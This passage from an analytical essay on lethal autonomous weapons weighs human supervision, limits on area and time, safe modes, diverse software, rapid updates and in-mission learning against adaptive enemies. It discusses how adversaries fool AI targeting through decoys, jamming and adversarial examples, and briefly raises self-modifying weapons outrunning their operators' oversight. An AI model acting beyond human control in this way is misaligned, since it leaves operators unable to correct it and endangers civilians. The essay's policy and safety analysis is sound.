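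The United States and Russia have long resisted a new treaty, arguing that existing humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. The United States has instead promoted national reviews and testing like those in Directive 3000.09. A government that runs its own tests can see classified results and update its methods faster than diplomats can amend a treaty, but other states have to trust its interpretation of "sufficient confidence".

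A treaty would face a similar problem. If it required every autonomous weapon to avoid unintended engagements at least 99.9 per cent of the time, the weapon with the hidden flaw would meet that standard in testing, where it failed 0.08 per cent of the time, but fall far short against an enemy who knew about the flaw. Negotiators would have to specify the opponents used in testing as well as the percentage, and governments would be reluctant to show each other the results. When states failed to agree in November 2026 to negotiate a binding treaty, no existing treaty specified how reliable or predictable an autonomous weapon had to be.

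## Measures meant to limit the failures, and how well they work

Testing can't find every way an enemy might make a weapon fail, so armies also need ways to limit the damage when it fails. They can supervise the weapon, restrict it, design it to hold fire, vary its software, update it quickly or let it learn. An adaptive enemy can weaken each of these measures, though some more easily than others.

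### A person who can stop the weapon

Sharkey's own answer to adaptive enemies was to keep a person in charge of targeting. In the summary that the ICRC printed in 2014, he set out five levels of human control:

1. a person deliberates about a target before starting any attack;
2. a program lists targets and a person chooses which to attack;
3. a program selects a target and a person must approve the attack;
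4. a program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack;
5. a program selects a target and attacks without human involvement.

Sharkey accepted levels 1 and 2 if the person has suitable conditions for deciding, and thought level 3 could be acceptable with enough time to deliberate. He considered levels 4 and 5 unacceptably risky. Weapons at those levels are autonomous, since they can attack without anyone's approval.

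Scharre argues in detail that a person can act as a safeguard, and gives the example of an American air attack in Serbia on 17 April 1999. An officer in an F-15E was steering a guided weapon towards the reported position of a radar, using the infrared picture from the weapon's nose. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture became clearer and showed what looked like a church steeple. Three seconds before impact, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field, whereas a weapon that only followed coordinates would have continued towards the reported position. The recording later showed a church and no identifiable radar.

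Scharre's main argument is about repeated errors. A person who fails to prevent the first wrongful attack may still prevent the tenth. Suppose a faulty weapon with 50 rounds treats every friendly aircraft as hostile, and 50 such aircraft come within reach. A supervisor has probability q of noticing each error before the weapon fires, and then switches it off. The expected number of wrongful attacks is about

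(1 − q) / q.

That is 0.1 if q is 0.9, and 9 if q is 0.1. So even a supervisor who overlooks nine errors in ten would prevent about 41 of the 50 attacks.

The formula assumes that the supervisor has an independent chance of catching each error. But a supervisor who has learned to trust the screen, as the Patriot crews of 2003 had, will probably miss the second error for the same reason as the first. Scharre still thinks that a fully autonomous Patriot could have shot down many more friendly aircraft, because people did regain control after each accident. His claim can't be tested, but it is a reasonable guess.

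C-RAM, an American system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells, depends less on one person's attention. Its software marks off a zone around each friendly aircraft and doesn't fire into it. A person must also confirm that the target is a rocket or shell. The software tracks aircraft better than a person could, and the person may notice something the programmers left out. The design is sensible, but Scharre gives no accident figures for C-RAM, so it is unclear how well it works.

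People also need time to judge each shot, and the enemy largely controls how much they get. By Scharre's count, at least 30 countries have defensive weapons that can fire unless somebody intervenes, because missiles might arrive faster than a crew could approve shots. A crew with 20 alarms an hour can spend three minutes on each, but with 200 it has 18 seconds. A large enough attack can therefore force defenders to move from approving each shot (Sharkey's level 3) to having only a limited time to veto it (level 4), whatever their policy was beforehand.

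Scharre hoped that people and machines together would do better than either alone, as they then did in chess. But he added in a footnote that when players had only 30 to 60 seconds per move, the human contributed nothing and might introduce errors. He expected this time threshold to rise as computers improved. They have improved greatly since 2016, which weakens the case for adding a person to a task as well defined as chess. A person is more likely to help when the problem involves something the program cannot represent, such as a church standing where a radar should be.

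Supervision from a distance also needs a working link. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* points out that a software "kill switch" works only while the link does and the weapon still responds to commands. Sailors can disable a weapon on their own ship by hand, but nobody can do that to a drone 50 kilometres away. Scharre suggests that a person in a nearby aircraft could approve targets over a short-range, jam-resistant link. This would put the person closer to the enemy, which drones are partly meant to avoid.

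Governments do not agree on how much control to require. *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the UN expert group GGE on LAWS, calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Varella (2026), writing for a disarmament campaign in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*, reports that in March 2026 the United States rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care". The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a UN transcript. In another transcript, Turkey says that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a government could accept the text and still use weapons at Sharkey's level 4.

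### Limits on place, time and target

A commander who can't supervise a weapon can still restrict where and for how long it operates, what it may attack and how many times it may attack. The expert group's draft lists all four limits. Their advantage is that nobody needs to know in advance why the weapon might fail.

Suppose a weapon encounters two civilian vehicles per square kilometre every hour and mistakes 0.5 per cent of them for military ones. If it patrols 100 square kilometres for five hours, it will encounter 1,000 civilian vehicles and attack about five. If it patrols ten square kilometres for half an hour, it will encounter ten and, on average, attack one vehicle every 20 patrols.

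Suppose an enemy raises the error rate to 50 per cent. The short patrol will again attack about five civilian vehicles, unless the weapon has only two rounds, in which case it can attack at most two. An enemy can cancel out the benefit of a smaller area or a shorter patrol by causing more errors, but can't make the weapon fire more rounds than it carries. An area limit also depends on the weapon measuring its own position accurately, which false satellite signals can prevent, while a timer is harder to interfere with.

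The ICRC found in 2014 that autonomous weapons already in use tended to be limited to defensive tasks, to attacking objects and vehicles rather than people, and to simple, predictable surroundings. Few accidents with these weapons are publicly known, which suggests that the limits help, though armies don't publish their near misses. Some experts at the ICRC's meeting doubted that armies would keep such weapons within those limits.

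The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) argues for limiting targets to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus can become a lawful target while it carries soldiers, but it may be carrying only civilians by the time the weapon strikes. A tank's status is much less likely to change. Earlier drafts of the UN text included this limit, but the July 2026 draft omitted it, and the ICRC asked states to restore it.

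The ICRC also wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. Scharre writes mainly about managing the risks of autonomous weapons, but he sees little military use for ones that target people. Missiles may arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot, but attackers on foot do not.

An enemy that learns the limits can exploit them. If a weapon attacks only tanks, the enemy can move its supplies by lorry, and if the weapon patrols for half an hour, the enemy can wait. A limit on target type also relies on the weapon's recognition software, so the weapon can still attack a good decoy tank. A narrow limit can't correct a bad human decision. The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia was apparently confined to one address, but its operators had chosen a petrol station. Limits on area, time and ammunition protect bystanders fairly well, but they also make the weapon less useful,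 so commanders who are losing have a reason to loosen them.

### Holding fire when something looks wrong

Designers can make a weapon hold fire, turn back or ask for instructions when its sensor data differ too much from its training data. For example, the software might score how unfamiliar a scene is and stop the attack if the score passes a threshold. This prevents some wrongful attacks, but it also causes the weapon to pass up some chances to attack legitimate targets.

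Suppose that when a vehicle looks strange, the weapon hits the right target 50 times in 100 and attacks something else 30 times. If the enemy's vehicles look strange in only 2 per cent of encounters, a safe mode that holds fire in those cases gives up one correct hit and prevents 0.6 wrongful attacks in every 100 encounters. But once the enemy learns about the safe mode, it can try to make all its vehicles look strange, and the weapon may then never fire, which protects the enemy as well as bystanders. If the owners raise the threshold for entering safe mode, some of the wrongful attacks will return.

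An enemy can also trigger a safe mode more easily than it can steer a weapon onto a chosen target, because it only needs to produce something unfamiliar. But if the drone comes back, engineers may learn from its recordings what the enemy did.

Losing the link to the operator can also trigger a fallback, and an enemy can cause this by jamming. Scharre describes three possible rules for an uncrewed vehicle that loses its link:

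| Rule | Attack targets people have already approved | Use lethal force in self-defence | Attack new targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Yes | No | No |
| Fail-dangerous | Yes | Yes, within limits | No |
| Fail-deadly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jamming prevents a fail-safe vehicle from attacking new targets. If the vehicle is fail-deadly, jamming cuts off its supervisor but leaves it free to attack, so the enemy can choose when it operates unsupervised.

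Whether a weapon should hold fire or attack by default depends on what happens if it does nothing. A drone hunting for tanks can usually return to base. An air defence battery that holds fire may let a missile hit the people it protects, and Scharre accepts that attacking by default (a "fail-deadly" rule) may sometimes be less risky for one's own forces. Safe modes could also leave a gap in the defence if a whole fleet of interceptors shut down at once, as many trading systems did in the flash crash of 2010.

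A safe mode works only if the program detects that something is wrong, which KataGo failed to do during the ring attack.

### Different programs in one fleet

Scharre worries most that many identical weapons with the same flaws might attack friendly forces at the same time. An army could reduce this risk by using several different programs in its weapons.

Suppose an enemy has a 10 per cent chance of finding a trick that defeats any given program. If the whole fleet uses one program, the enemy has a 10 per cent chance of defeating every drone. If the army divides the fleet equally among four programs, and a trick against one doesn't work on the others, the chance of losing the whole fleet falls to 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. However, the chance of losing at least a quarter of it rises to 34 per cent. The average loss is 10 per cent of the fleet in both cases.

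Variety makes it much less likely that all the drones fail at once, though it doesn't make them more reliable on average. Most armies would probably accept that trade-off when failure means that drones miss their targets. It is less attractive for unintended engagements, because an attack on a village by a quarter of the fleet may be almost as bad as an attack by all of it.

The calculation also assumes that the programs fail independently. Scharre describes how backup systems failed together at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011. The plant had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls. A tsunami more than 40 feet high came over the walls and disabled 12 of the generators because they stood on low ground. Programs that learned from the same photographs, or that depend on the same type of camera, may also share a weakness that makes them fail together.

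In Go, the ring attack rarely beat other programs until someone who understood it adapted it to them. Running different programs on different drones will therefore probably slow an enemy who copies what worked last time, but do less against one who knows why it worked. Assigning the programs to drones at random would also help, for the same reason that mixing seekers at random does.

Each extra program needs its own tests and updates, and the programs may interact badly. An army with a small budget might do better to test one program thoroughly than four poorly.

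### Updates from the front

When an enemy finds a tactic that works, engineers can retrain the weapon's software between missions. *Tactically Adaptable Robotic Autonomous Systems and Artificial Intelligence (RASAI) as a Capability* (an article by West, Keene and colleagues from the Australian Army's research centre) calls for new versions to be ready within 24 to 72 hours. Units would save the data from failed missions, specialists would use it to retrain the software, and the new version would be tested in a simulator before anyone installed it.

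In mid-2022, Russian forces in Ukraine introduced camouflage and decoys that confused the recognition software on Ukrainian reconnaissance drones. Soldiers and volunteer engineers retrained the software on new pictures, and within days a patch restored the drones' ability to find Russian positions. The account is second-hand and gives no detection rates, so it is evidence that fast repairs are possible, but it doesn't show how well they work. After jamming in a NATO exercise, technicians worked overnight to fit robotic vehicles with radios on different frequencies and an optical link.

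West and colleagues also argue that the Marines who hid under a cardboard box would have done worse on later days if engineers had retrained the robot. Retraining probably would have helped the robot detect people under cardboard boxes. But retrained Go programs resisted the attacks they had trained against and still lost to variations of them, so the Marines might have evaded the robot again with a different method.

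Frequent updates create a risk of their own. Suppose each one has a 2 per cent chance of introducing a serious fault that a quick check misses. With one update a month, the chance of at least one such fault in a year is

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22 per cent.

Such a fault is almost certain with daily updates, which West and colleagues suggest as a possibility. Keeping the yearly risk at 5 per cent would require a risk of about one in 7,000 per update.

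West and colleagues warn that improvised changes can skip quality checks and leave similar machines with incompatible software. They propose that officials agree in advance on what units may change without full recertification. Their precedent is electronic warfare aircraft, for which staff already update lists of enemy radar signals in or near the war zone. But unlike adding a signal to a list, retraining a neural network to handle one thing may change how it handles others. The UN expert group's draft also calls for a legal review of changes that significantly affect how a weapon selects targets, and such a review would be hard to complete overnight.

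An army could require the old and new versions of a weapon's software to agree before the weapon attacks. The update then couldn't cause a wrongful attack that the old version wouldn't have made. But it also couldn't help the weapon attack a tank whose new camouflage had fooled the old version, which may have been the reason for the update.

The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which carefully controls submarines' design, materials, construction and testing, is much slower but has had good results. Scharre quotes an admiral's testimony that the navy lost 16 submarines to non-combat causes between 1915 and 1963. From the start of the programme in 1963 until the testimony in 2003, it lost one, which the programme had not certified. The programme can work slowly because the dangers it guards against don't change every month, as an enemy's tactics can.

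### Learning during use

A weapon that learned during a mission would not need to wait for an update. But Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, fear that a program that changes itself could exceed its operators' ability to monitor it. They support this with arguments and imagined scenarios, not experiments. West and colleagues consider adaptation during contact with the enemy unrealistic with current technology.

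Even very simple learning creates a dilemma. Suppose a weapon gives lorries a suspicion score of 0.8, attacks them only while the score is above 0.5, and multiplies the score by 0.9 each time a lorry passes harmlessly. After five harmless lorries the score is 0.47, so an enemy who sends five empty lorries can safely send a sixth full of ammunition.

If the weapon multiplies the score by 0.99 instead, the enemy has to send 47 harmless lorries first. But the weapon then also needs 47 sightings to adjust when the enemy really has stopped using lorries and the ones on the road belong to civilians. Faster adjustment would also let the enemy mislead the weapon faster. If the enemy misled it in the opposite direction, so that it treated vehicles only civilians use as suspect, that would be the gaming Sharkey feared.

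Designers can limit how far the score may move in one mission, which reduces both the danger and the benefit. They can also have people check what the weapon has learned before it acts on that learning, but it then has to wait for people again, much as it would for an ordinary update.

Under the expert group's draft, a weapon should not be able to change its mission parameters significantly without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". This seems to allow a drone to learn how to fly with a damaged wing but not to learn new kinds of target. The distinction makes sense because a drone that learns the wrong targets may kill civilians, which is worse than the crash that would probably result from learning to fly badly.

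### Machines compared with soldiers

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, spoke at the same ICRC meeting as Sharkey in 2014 and began with the mistakes and crimes of human soldiers. He argued that a robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can wait when an identification is uncertain. It doesn't become frightened or angry, and it may be able to combine information from more sensors than a person could. Arkin also pointed to "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress ignore information that conflicts with what they already believe. Such errors are thought to have led the crew of the American warship Vincennes to shoot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

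Arkin thought machines could eventually follow the law of war better than soldiers do, "but not soon and not easily". He meant narrow situations where the machines would work alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards. His prototype had run only in simulation.

A robot's lack of fear is an advantage, but it doesn't protect the robot from deception, and it will still attack a convincing decoy. Waiting when it is uncertain is a kind of safe mode, which an enemy can exploit by making everything look uncertain. Enemies also deceive soldiers and can exploit their fear and anger, so machines' vulnerability to deception isn't enough to show that soldiers would do better.

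In *AI in Weapons*, two Australian researchers, Scholz and Galliott, propose that people choose the targets as they do now, but that the weapon carry a program to call off the strike if it unexpectedly detects a protected symbol such as a red cross, a protected site or a sign of surrender. Their proposal is narrower than Arkin's prototype, which was meant to reason about everything the law permits and which they consider much harder to get right.

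Suppose that ten of 1,000 planned strikes would mistakenly hit a marked hospital or ambulance, and that the program recognises the markings in eight of these cases, leaving two wrongful strikes. If somebody hides the markings from the program, all ten strikes go ahead, as they would have done without it. If enemy soldiers paint red crosses on their own vehicles, some lawful targets escape. Fooling the program therefore can't cause more wrongful strikes than there would be without it, unless commanders choose targets less carefully because they rely on it.

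On the problem of false red crosses, Scholz and Galliott say that misusing the symbol is already illegal and that armies could check suspicious ones with the Red Cross. They also discuss images altered to fool neural networks, citing an experiment in which markings that looked like ordinary wear made a network read stop signs as speed limit signs every time. Another team used a program that first located the sign in the scene, and it recognised every sign correctly. Both experiments date from 2017, so they are a poor guide to how well today's attacks would work against today's software.

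They conclude that the moral case for such AI "remains undiminished" by countermeasures. This is largely right for a program that can only call off strikes. It doesn't follow for an autonomous weapon that selects its own targets, because fooling the weapon can start an attack nobody intended.

To decide whether machines or soldiers are safer, researchers would have to compare them under the same countermeasures. Suppose that without countermeasures soldiers attack the wrong target 4 per cent of the time and a machine does so 1 per cent of the time. With countermeasures, the figures are 10 and 30 per cent. If c is the share of encounters in which the enemy uses countermeasures, the machine makes fewer wrongful attacks only when

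1 + 29c < 4 + 6c,

which means when c is below about 13 per cent. The machine would look four times safer in ordinary tests and could still be the worse choice in war.

Neither Arkin's summary nor Scholz and Galliott's paper compares soldiers with machines in this way. The Go experiments allow a rough comparison, since human amateurs beat the attacker that defeated KataGo. But the humans had an unfair advantage, because the attacker had trained specifically against KataGo. A fair trial would give one team time to prepare against soldiers and another team the same time to prepare against the machine. It would also test soldiers working with the machine, and would count attacks on the wrong target separately from misses. CSIS says that AI in Ukraine can detect decoys that fool people, which is weak evidence in the machine's favour, but it gives no success rates for either.
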